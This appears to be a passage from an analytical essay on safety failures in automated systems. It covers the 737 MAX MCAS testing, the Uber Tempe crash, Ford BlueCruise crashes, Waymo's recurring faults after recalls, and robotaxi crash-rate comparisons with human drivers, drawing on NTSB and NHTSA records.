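Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in September 2019 that the test moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate the sensor failure behind the movement. A real sensor failure also makes the control column shake to warn of a stall, and triggers warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. Pilots in the simulator faced one problem, whereas the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crews had to work out which of several alarms mattered while MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

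There had been at least one warning. According to a 2020 report by a US House committee, a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond to unintended activation in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic.

Lion Air's aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight. That crew, with an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, eventually switched off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser and landed safely at their destination. The crew of flight 610 did not find this solution. After that crash, Boeing reminded airlines of the procedure, and the Ethiopian crew did switch off the motor. But by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual wheel far enough. They apparently restored electric power, and MCAS activated again.

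The Ethiopian authorities attributed the sensor failure in the second crash to an electrical problem, while the NTSB thought that a bird had probably struck the sensor and that the Ethiopian report included too little about the crew's performance. Boeing's test was flawed under either explanation, because a bird strike and an electrical fault would both have set off the alarms that the test left out. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare the two sensors and to activate only once for each event.

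### Uber: 5.6 seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was not at a crosswalk. The road was dry and had street lighting. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's logs.

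| Seconds before impact | Speed | Software's label for her | Predicted path, or the car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
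| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer round |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency recognised, braking held back |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Bicycle | Hold ends; alarm sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | – | Human operator turns the steering wheel |

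The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal typical of its type. A vehicle, for example, would normally continue along its lane. The software assigned no such goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that they would cross if it tracked their movement and kept labelling them as pedestrians, but it never gave this woman that label. Each time it changed her label, it also discarded her earlier positions, which showed that she was moving across the road.

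According to the NTSB, the system failed to label the pedestrian correctly because its design made no provision for jaywalking. This accounts better for the system's failure to assign her a goal than for its repeated changes of label. The training data may also have included few people pushing bicycles, but this is a guess.

When the software finally detected the emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false detections would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. During the delay, the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but no alarm sounded when the delay began. Afterwards, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

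The lost tracking history probably mattered more than the delay, which has received much of the attention. With 1.2 seconds left, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. The software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it build up by only 5 metres per second squared each second. Braking at once within those limits would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 35. With 2.6 seconds left, the car was about 50 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 within the same limits. These figures ignore any lag in the brakes, but they suggest that the car could have stopped in time if the software had kept track of the pedestrian.

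The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movement with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling at about 43 mph, the system's limit for detecting pedestrians. In independent track tests, the standard car also either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed substantially.

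Uber had anticipated crossings like this one. It trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that behaved like jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely met real ones. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Even if every trip covered the full 11.2-mile loop under software control, the total would be 560,000 miles. By the 3/n rule, driving that far without a death could show only that the death rate was below about one per 190,000 miles, a limit hundreds of times the human rate. An operator who took over early would also have prevented a crash that might have revealed the fault.

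Uber relied on its operators to cover known gaps in the software. This operator was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate safety culture as the source of several contributing factors. The self-driving division had no safety department, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. About five months before the crash, it had cut each car's crew from two people to one, partly so that it could run more cars. It filmed the operators but rarely reviewed the recordings.

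Uber later updated the software to keep an object's history when its label changed and to account for jaywalking. It also removed the one-second delay, restored Volvo's emergency braking and put two people back in each car. It reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, where false alarms should be easier to avoid.

### Ford BlueCruise: stationary cars at motorway speed

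BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system, steers and controls speed on certain mapped motorways while the driver's hands are off the wheel. The driver must still watch the road and be ready to take over. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes eight days apart in 2024. In each, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E struck a stationary car at night.

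| | San Antonio, 24 February | Philadelphia, 3 March |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact | 75 mph | 72 mph |
| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph, in a work zone |
| Deaths | 1 | 2 |
| Recorded braking or evasive steering before impact | None | None |

Two parts of the system could have braked the car. The first was the adaptive cruise control, which slows the car for traffic ahead. Ford had designed it so that above 65 mph it would not slow for a stationary vehicle that its sensors had never detected moving. At those speeds, the car must identify objects from further away and is more likely to mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car. Ford was concerned that the car would then brake unnecessarily and endanger the traffic behind. The owner's manual warned that cruise control was not a collision-avoidance system but did not mention the 65 mph rule.

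The second was automatic emergency braking, which had no such rule but required strong agreement between the radar and the camera. In Philadelphia, the combined sensors detected a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact, with too little confidence to trigger the brakes. The car's software requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help. The San Antonio car did not save the equivalent data, possibly because it lost power in the crash.

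The NTSB found no mechanical defects in either car. Ford told investigators that it would not expect this generation of radar and cameras to brake reliably for a stationary vehicle in such conditions, and that its approach to false detections was consistent with the industry's. The NTSB largely accepted Ford's point about braking, concluding that both crashes were probably beyond what the collision-avoidance systems could handle. But these findings don't settle whether it was sensible to let people drive hands-free at those speeds.

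Standard tests could not have exposed the limitation. With a stationary car ahead, the US government tested collision warnings at up to 45 mph and automatic braking at up to 25 mph. The US insurance industry tested at up to 25 mph, and the European programme at up to about 50 mph. The Mach-E did well in all three programmes. From September 2029, a new US standard will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph and to apply the brakes at up to about 90 mph. Even partial braking could save lives. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit at about 39 mph if it braked early enough to have stopped from 62 mph. According to a study the NTSB cites, the chance of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at 74 mph and less than 1% at 39 mph.

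Ford relied on drivers to cover these limits and used a camera to check where they were looking. The system alerted drivers after they looked away for five seconds, but a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds reset the timer. The San Antonio driver had been looking at directions to a charging station. Although he received two alerts, he spent between 14 and 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash looking away from the road.

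The Philadelphia driver was probably over the legal alcohol limit and appears to have been holding a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators put another driver in the same position, the system classified looking at a phone as looking through the windscreen. At 71 mph, the stopped car would have been visible for at most about five seconds, compared with nearly eight at the speed limit. The car in front had swerved round it but lost control and hit the barriers, so avoiding the collision was not easy even for a driver who was watching the road.

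The NTSB named the drivers' failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes, and linked their distraction to overreliance on the automation. It listed the system's inability to detect and respond to the stationary car as a contributing factor in the San Antonio crash. For the Philadelphia crash, it instead criticised Ford for failing to integrate speed control properly with BlueCruise, which allowed the driver to go 27 mph over the limit. Ford also let drivers switch off emergency braking while using BlueCruise. The NTSB praised Ford for limiting hands-free driving to mapped roads and for monitoring drivers' eyes. Two organisations that rate such systems had placed BlueCruise above many competitors.

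### Known conditions, left out of the tests

All four accidents involved conditions that somebody in the organisation knew about, or could have looked up.

| Accident | What the developer already had | A test that could have exposed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 | The planned trajectory | Run the real navigation unit on that trajectory |
| 737 MAX | A test pilot's slow reaction in a simulator | Simulate a failed sensor with every alarm it causes |
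| Uber | Operators' experience of jaywalkers, and dummies to imitate them | Send a dummy with a bicycle across a closed track and let the software respond alone |
| Ford | Its own rule about stationary vehicles above 65 mph | Approach a dummy car at 75 mph at night, and study in a simulator whether distracted drivers react |

The difficulty with the tests in the last column was organisational, because each would have had to combine things that the developers handled separately. None of them needed a clever search algorithm. Ariane's engineers had a trajectory and a navigation unit, and Boeing's had a model of the aircraft's alarms and a test of pilots' reactions. When people test each part under conditions that another team has specified, every part can pass even if an assumption about those conditions is wrong.

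The developers also had safety reasons for their choices. Uber and Ford both wanted to avoid needless braking, which can cause crashes. Other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's test cars 25 times in about 18 months, although the NTSB does not say how many of those crashes followed unnecessary braking. Ariane's engineers wanted spare processor capacity. Their mistake was to assume that a choice that had been reasonable under one set of conditions would be reasonable under another.

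In three of the four cases, the developer relied on a person to deal with what the machine could not. How well this works depends on two probabilities:

chance of a crash = chance that the system misses the hazard × chance that the person then misses it too

A system that performs well in normal conditions can make its driver less likely to catch the failures that remain. The NTSB cites research which found that people are worse at noticing failures when automation seldom fails, and concludes that "humans are very poor at this task". Suppose a system misses one hazard in 100 and its driver misses 5% of those, so together they miss one in 2,000. If an improved system misses only one in 1,000, but its driver has come to rely on it and misses half of those, together they still miss one in 2,000. This explanation fits the 737 MAX less well, because its pilots were paying attention but had too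 much to interpret at once.

### The flights and drives that ended safely

Accident investigations provide very good evidence of how an accident happened, often to a fraction of a second, and of who decided what beforehand. They are of little use for estimating how often similar decisions cause harm, because investigators do not examine projects where the same decision turned out well.

The four cases include some evidence of outcomes other than accidents. Ariane's engineers left three conversions unprotected, and only one of them failed. The same alignment routine had caused no such failure on Ariane 4. One Lion Air crew survived the MCAS fault, and another crew died when it recurred the next day. Nobody outside Ford can say how often the 65 mph rule kept a car from braking for a bridge, so we can't weigh the rule's benefits against the deaths.

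Companies may not know about all the accidents. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash about two weeks later from a post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later when the NTSB contacted it. The data its cars transmitted did not include whether the airbags had deployed. Operators that log every trip, such as Waymo, can provide more records of uneventful trips.

Accident investigations don't estimate how often a failure will occur, but a separate analysis sometimes can. After the Lion Air crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calculated that an uncorrected MAX fleet might have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The estimate came too late to inform the original design, and the FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction.

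These four accidents are a selective sample too, chosen because they are well documented and fit the subject. Many other accidents result from worn parts, poor maintenance or recklessness, so these four cannot show what share of accidents comes from untested conditions.

### Hindsight bias

Once we know something happened, we tend to think it was more predictable than it was. This is called hindsight bias, and it can make a defensible decision look negligent. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked one group whether a city should pay for a precaution against a flood. Only 24% thought a flood was likely enough to justify it. Another group received much the same information but also learned that the flood had happened, and 57% of them judged the city negligent for not taking the precaution. Reminding people to guard against hindsight made no clear difference.

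A reader of an accident report is in the position of the second group. The report brings together a handful of relevant facts that were once scattered among thousands of others. Lions and his colleagues could go straight to the horizontal velocity value, whereas the original engineers had to consider the whole rocket. A test pilot's slow reaction stands out in a report about MCAS, but a large aircraft programme produces many worrying test results, and most are not followed by a crash.

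Hindsight bias affects judgements about how dangerous the gaps in testing and design should have looked at the time. It doesn't affect the finding that nobody ran the navigation unit on Ariane 5's trajectory, which is a matter of record, or the finding that Uber trained its operators for jaywalkers while its software had no provision for them. The judgement about Uber is less exposed to this bias than the one about Ariane, because pedestrians cross roads away from crosswalks every day and Uber's staff kept encountering them. In Ford's case, the published evidence doesn't show whether the risk from stationary cars looked large at the time compared with the risk from false braking.

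Researchers could measure how much of the apparent negligence comes from hindsight. They could collect the design documents of, say, 50 automated functions, some that later caused accidents and some with long safe records, and remove anything that reveals the outcome. Experienced engineers would then mark the assumptions they considered dangerous. If they marked the fatal assumptions much more often than the harmless ones, better reviews could have prevented some of the accidents. If they marked both equally often, the warnings in accident reports would be much less useful for prediction than they seem. The main obstacle is getting the documents, since companies rarely release them for a system that has not crashed.

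## Failures that returned after repair in one robotaxi fleet

Accident investigations usually end before anyone knows whether the repair was good enough. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has a longer record. In 2025 and 2026 it found several faults in its cars, changed their software or restricted where they could drive, and kept thousands of them in service. Comparing the cars' failures before and after these changes gives a rough test of whether the repairs worked.

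Many of the dates and counts come from software recalls, in which a company formally tells NHTSA that a vehicle's software has a safety defect. Waymo owns its whole fleet and updates it remotely, so no car has to visit a garage, and Waymo sometimes files the recall after the repair.

| Failure | Repair | Cars recalled | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | Software update, 5–17 November 2025 | 3,067 | More passings, and a new federal inquiry in November 2026 |
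| Driving into flooded roads | Limits on where and when the cars drive, 20 April 2026 | 3,791 | Service paused in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were entering flooded streets |
| Entering freeway construction zones | Software update, 16–29 June 2026 | 3,871 | Eleven incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November |

### Stopped school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta with no human operator stopped beside such a bus, then drove round the front of it, close to children who were getting off, and past the stop arm. NHTSA described the incident in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice that opened a federal investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought it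 very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

Waymo explained the cause in December, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August, Waymo released software that changed how its cars predicted other road users' movements, and most of the fleet received it in mid-September. After the update, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the road. The failure arose from the combination of the new predictions and the older feature, which had not caused this behaviour before. Waymo's system had already driven more than 100 million miles when the update introduced the failure.

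Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October. On 30 October a company committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release, and every affected car had it by 17 November. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all for incidents between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions. The fleet was driving two million miles a week and receiving nearly two citations a week, or about one per 1.2 million miles. At that rate, a company testing a few cars might never have seen the failure.

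On 20 November the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving when children get on and off buses, and Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). By 1 December the district had counted 20 citations since the start of the school year, and said that the latest came after the update. Atlanta's schools knew of six more cases. The Austin district complained that the updates were "clearly not working as intended", according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. A violation between 5 and 17 November would be weak evidence that the updates had failed, because the car involved might not yet have had the new software.

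The difference between the two counts is better evidence: Austin alone counted 20 citations, while Waymo attributed 12 to the recalled fault. At least eight therefore had another cause, or one that Waymo had not yet established, so correcting the conflict between the feature and the predictions might not have prevented them. When it announced the recall, Waymo nevertheless said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

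Austin's is also the district in Koopman's example, which tried to help train the cars to stop for its buses.

An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 had a cause that the recall did not cover. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, reconstructs it from video. At about 7:55 in the morning, on a dry road in clear daylight, an empty Waymo car approaching a school bus from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent a question to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on past the extended stop arms.

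Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did. The Waymo had behaved better than those drivers until it received the wrong answer. Investigators have not yet determined the probable cause or explained what the assistant could see. Two days later, the district reported another passing, of a bus on a special-needs route.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The inquiry covered 2,895 cars, and NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished the repair. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March. Both statements appear in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

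NHTSA's statement does not prove that the repair failed, because the period after the repair was much longer than the one before it. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the repair, and schools were open for about 36 of the weeks between the repair and the inquiry. Even if the repair had cut weekly incidents by 70%, most incidents would still have happened after it.

Waymo's reply changes this calculation to the company's disadvantage. If the incidents, and not only the citations, stopped by the end of March, those after the November update happened in about 15 weeks of term. For most of the total to fall in those weeks, the weekly rate must have stayed above 60% of its earlier level. The update would then have prevented at most about 40% of weekly incidents, although the reduction per bus encountered could be larger if the cars were driving more.

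However, the absence of citations since March is strong evidence that something eventually worked. At the old rate, the roughly 20 school weeks since then would have produced about 34 citations, or about 17 if enforcement had become half as thorough. Most likely, the November update fixed one cause and later changes, which Waymo has not described in detail, fixed most of the others.

### When the person is busy or wrong

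The error on 12 January came from a person whose job was to catch the software's errors. For remote assistance to work, four things have to go right:

- the car's software must recognise that it needs help
- the request must reach a person who is free to answer in time
- the person must give the right answer
- the car must be safe while it waits

A power cut on 20 December 2025 affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights on many main roads. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car would sometimes request confirmation from a person that it was safe to go. The difficulty was in getting a response, whereas in Austin the only problem was that the response was wrong.

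The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, according to Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But so many cars sent confirmation requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo then paused its service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves.

A backlog like this can grow quickly. Suppose 20 assistants each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. At 30 requests a minute, there is hardly any waiting. If a power cut raises the number to 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a car that sends a new one will wait 15 minutes for an answer. If it waits in the middle of a junction, it may block other cars, which then send requests too.

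Bryant Walker Smith, a scholar of the law of automated driving, observed that some robotaxis were blocking others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he argues that the order in which assistants answer matters, because one car may have to move before the others can. He also speculated about causes other than a shortage of staff. The power cut might have disrupted the wireless network, or the cars' software might have rejected every action the assistants could propose. Waymo's later explanation supports the idea of a queue of requests, but the company did not publish how many cars asked for help, how many people were on duty or how long the cars waited.

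A company can learn little from an average day about how many cars will need help at once in a power cut. If each car independently has a 1% chance of needing help at any moment, a fleet of 1,000 will seldom have more than 20 cars waiting. But 500 will be waiting if one event causes half the fleet to need help.

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was small, and says they worked in smaller outages. It decided to give the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should shorten the queue of requests, but it also removes some human checks at junctions where a police officer may be directing traffic. Waymo's cars did not always handle officers correctly. In November 2026 it filed a recall after a collision involving a car that had been following an officer's directions when something temporarily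 blocked the officer from view. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo completed an update for this on 6 November. The report does not connect that collision with the changes made after the power cut.

Remote assistance is even harder to rely on at high speed. A car travelling at 65 mph would cover almost 900 metres during a 30-second wait for an answer. A car that does not detect the danger will not request help at all.

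### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road in San Antonio with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car drove in at reduced speed.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo said the defect was that its cars might slow for floodwater on faster roads but not stop. The cars had recognised the hazard but responded inadequately, so more photographs of floods would not necessarily have helped. Waymo does not explain in the filing why it treated slowing down as enough, but the risk of being hit from behind may have played a part.

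Waymo changed the cars' operational design domain that same day, using weather controls and new maps to keep them away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. By early May all 3,791 recalled cars had this restriction. Waymo was still developing a permanent repair, which NHTSA (2026) told it to describe in an amended report.

This kind of restriction works only if the company can predict where the water will be. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The report does not give the speed limits of those streets. The April restriction did not cover slower roads, so it may not have applied. If it did apply, either the forecast or the maps missed the flood. Pausing service across a whole state avoids both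 problems, but it also leaves passengers without cars on many dry streets.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. On 11 April 2026, a car in Phoenix drove past signs that closed a ramp and entered a construction zone, the first such incursion that Waymo listed for regulators. Five more cases occurred on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had given the cars better information about planned closures.

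On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a closed lane. Better information about planned closures did not prevent this. Waymo attributed the new incidents to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. A passenger on a ride that month told reporters that the car sped up among the signs and lights while police followed it.

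Waymo stopped freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on a recall on 8 June. According to the amended filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the recall covered 3,871 cars, all with Waymo's fifth-generation system, and freeway driving began to resume on 25 June. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them priority over other freeway hazards and reduced speed when the car might be inside one. Waymo also let remote assistants do more if a car entered a construction zone.

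By autumn the cars were entering closed lanes again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) summarises the next filing, which lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. This recall covered 4,488 cars because it included the sixth-generation system as well as the fifth. The figure of 3,871 is from a different recall.

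The dates are a little less clear. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* cites a spokesman for California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which regulates driverless cars in the state, as saying that three cars entered a construction zone on 5 November. It also reports that on the next day a car tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. If the spokesman and the filing are both right, the three cars of 5 November are among the first eight incidents, and the three of 9 November are a separate group.

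On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV noted that the latest incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective action for those in May. Waymo then suspended freeway service in its other markets too, but kept testing with specialists behind the wheel. It filed the new recall on 19 November without a finished repair. A spokesperson described the recalls as "standard steps" in refining the technology, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*.

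By September, there was only weak evidence that the June repair had worked. The cars had been back on freeways for nearly three months with no listed incursion, but the filings also list none in the first five months of freeway service, when the cars had no repair. In about six months up to 19 May, there were only three days with listed incursions. If such days came at random and at the same rate after the repair, there would be about a one in five chance of none between 25 June and 1 October. The list may also be incomplete, because Waymo mentions "other events" that it considered in May.

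The number of cars is a poor guide for the same reason. Thirteen cars entered construction zones in spring, twelve of them on just two days. Waymo could limit such clusters by automatically warning the other cars as soon as one enters a closed lane.

### Why the failures came back

Each repair may have been too narrow. The school bus record is the strongest evidence for this. Waymo identified a specific conflict in its software and removed it, but that conflict did not explain at least eight citations in Austin, and the incident of 12 January began with a wrong answer from a person. On the freeway, Waymo dealt with planned closures in April, its cars encountered cones in May, and by November one was trying to pass a police roadblock. A human driver may take a ramp sign, a row of cones and a line of patrol cars all to mean that the lane is closed, but the record suggests that Waymo's repairs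 did not cover all of these signals.

The failures involving school buses and police officers may form another family. In the recalled school bus fault, the car stopped or slowed correctly but then moved before the bus had finished. In the collision that involved an officer directing traffic, the car at first obeyed but then failed to stay stopped when the officer was out of view. A rule against moving until the car has good evidence that the order to stop has ended might have helped in both cases. It would also make cars wait longer at junctions, which caused trouble during the power cut.

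The data may also have failed to transfer from one setting to another. A company can add examples of cones from one road and find that its cars still misread cones on another. The Austin car of 12 January recognised the bus well enough to stop, but it still had to request help to tell whether the signals were active, in good daylight and two months after the update. This suggests that recognising the signals remained a problem. The district's examples may still have been useful, because they could have reached the software later or helped in cases that nobody reported. Waymo has publicly attributed the autumn freeway incidents only to "unusual circumstances", so outsiders can't tell whether its software lacked examples or mishandled conditions already covered in its training.

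More driving could produce more incidents even if each encounter had become safer. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* reports that Waymo provided hundreds of thousands of rides a week in December 2025 and over half a million by the following spring. Its freeway service also spread to Miami in May and Austin in September. Expansion to new cities cannot explain the two California incidents that the DMV described, because freeway service there was already a year old. Extra trips within the Bay Area might explain part of the increase over the summer, but no one can check this unless Waymo publishes how many closed lanes its cars encountered.

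NHTSA told Waymo to report how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, and which software version was running in each incident, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter of 3 December. If Waymo's cars passed stopped buses ten times in 1,000 encounters before a repair and ten times in 10,000 afterwards, the failure rate would have fallen by 90%, but the public count would have stayed the same.

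Better reporting may also have raised the counts. The bus in the January incident had cameras aimed at vehicles that pass its stop arm, while most road hazards have no camera aimed at them. After the first news reports, parents, police and journalists had more reason to watch for Waymo's cars. NHTSA's letter also used a broader definition than the recall, covering any passing of a bus with its stop arm extended, whatever the software had been doing beforehand. But better reporting can't explain why a repaired car passed a bus at all. It is also a weaker explanation for the freeway incidents, because Waymo supplied the lists for both spring and autumn.

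The explanations can all be partly true. Waymo could separate them by replaying the autumn incidents in simulation with both the pre-June software and the repaired version. If the old version entered the closed lanes much more often, the repair helped, and greater exposure would explain more of the recurrence. If both versions failed equally often, the repair did not help in those scenes. Replaying the spring incidents with the repaired version would show whether the repair fixed even the cases that prompted it.

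These failures are also a selected sample, because successful repairs attract much less attention than failed ones. In May 2025, Waymo recalled 1,212 cars because their software sometimes failed to detect chains, gates and similar barriers, which had led to at least seven low-speed crashes between 2022 and 2024. Waymo had updated every affected car by late December 2024, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*. None of the later recalls described here concerns chains or gates, which is weak evidence that the repair held.

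Waymo's record alone cannot show whether it repairs its cars better or worse than other companies do. Suppose a competitor had the same fault with school buses and drove one-fiftieth as far under the same enforcement. In the seven weeks when Waymo's fault led to 12 citations, the competitor would have had almost an 80% chance of receiving none. It might then have expanded its fleet without knowing about the fault.

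## Crash rates and what they leave out

Despite these failures, Waymo's cars appear to crash much less often than human drivers on comparable city streets. The evidence comes from Waymo itself, from researchers funded by US insurers, and from the crash reports that NHTSA has required from operators of automated vehicles since 2021.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the newest peer-reviewed comparison and covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. It is Waymo's own research. The largest reduction in crash rates relative to the human benchmarks was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

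Waymo applies the same methods to newer data on its website. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
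| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The approximate counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and numbers of avoided crashes. The intervals are calculated as if the human crash rate were known exactly, so they account for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not for a poorly matched human benchmark.

To build that benchmark, Waymo's researchers use police-reported crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways, and give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. The weighting matters because the human benchmark for serious crashes is 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco but 0.10 in Phoenix. The researchers also raise the human injury rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

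The human drivers in the benchmark include drunk and distracted ones, and many of their cars are old. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so the age of the cars seems to explain little of the difference. A similar comparison with sober, attentive drivers is harder, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

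### What other researchers found

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in the preprint *Rise of the machines*, analysed the federal crash reports for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which funded the work. The study is not completely independent of Waymo, because it used the company's mileage figures and two of the three authors had previously written guidelines for such studies with Waymo researchers.

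Companies had to report even trivial contacts, so the researchers read each account and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of 736 crashes. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%). Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

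Despite this agreement, the benchmarks differ widely. In San Francisco, the human injury-crash rate is 1.27 per million miles according to Teoh and colleagues and 6.71 according to Waymo. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains only part of the gap. Geography probably explains much of the rest, because the first benchmark covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's gives more weight to the streets its cars use. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco is 76% with the first benchmark and 90% with the second.

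Empty cars also improve Waymo's injury figures. In 31 of the 64 crashes, nobody was in the Waymo vehicle. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, calculates that empty vehicles explain about 42% of the difference between automated and human-driven vehicles in the share of crashes that injure someone. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off airbags fell by about as much as injury crashes. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show that the injury reduction would be as large if every car carried a passenger.

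Jang compared the mix of crash types instead of crash rates, so the comparison could include companies that don't publish their mileage. In rear-end crashes, automated vehicles struck another vehicle about 0.12 times as often as they were struck. For human drivers, the ratio is 1. Without the largest operator, the ratio for automated vehicles was 0.14, but its interval ran from 0 to 0.45, so the evidence about other companies is limited.

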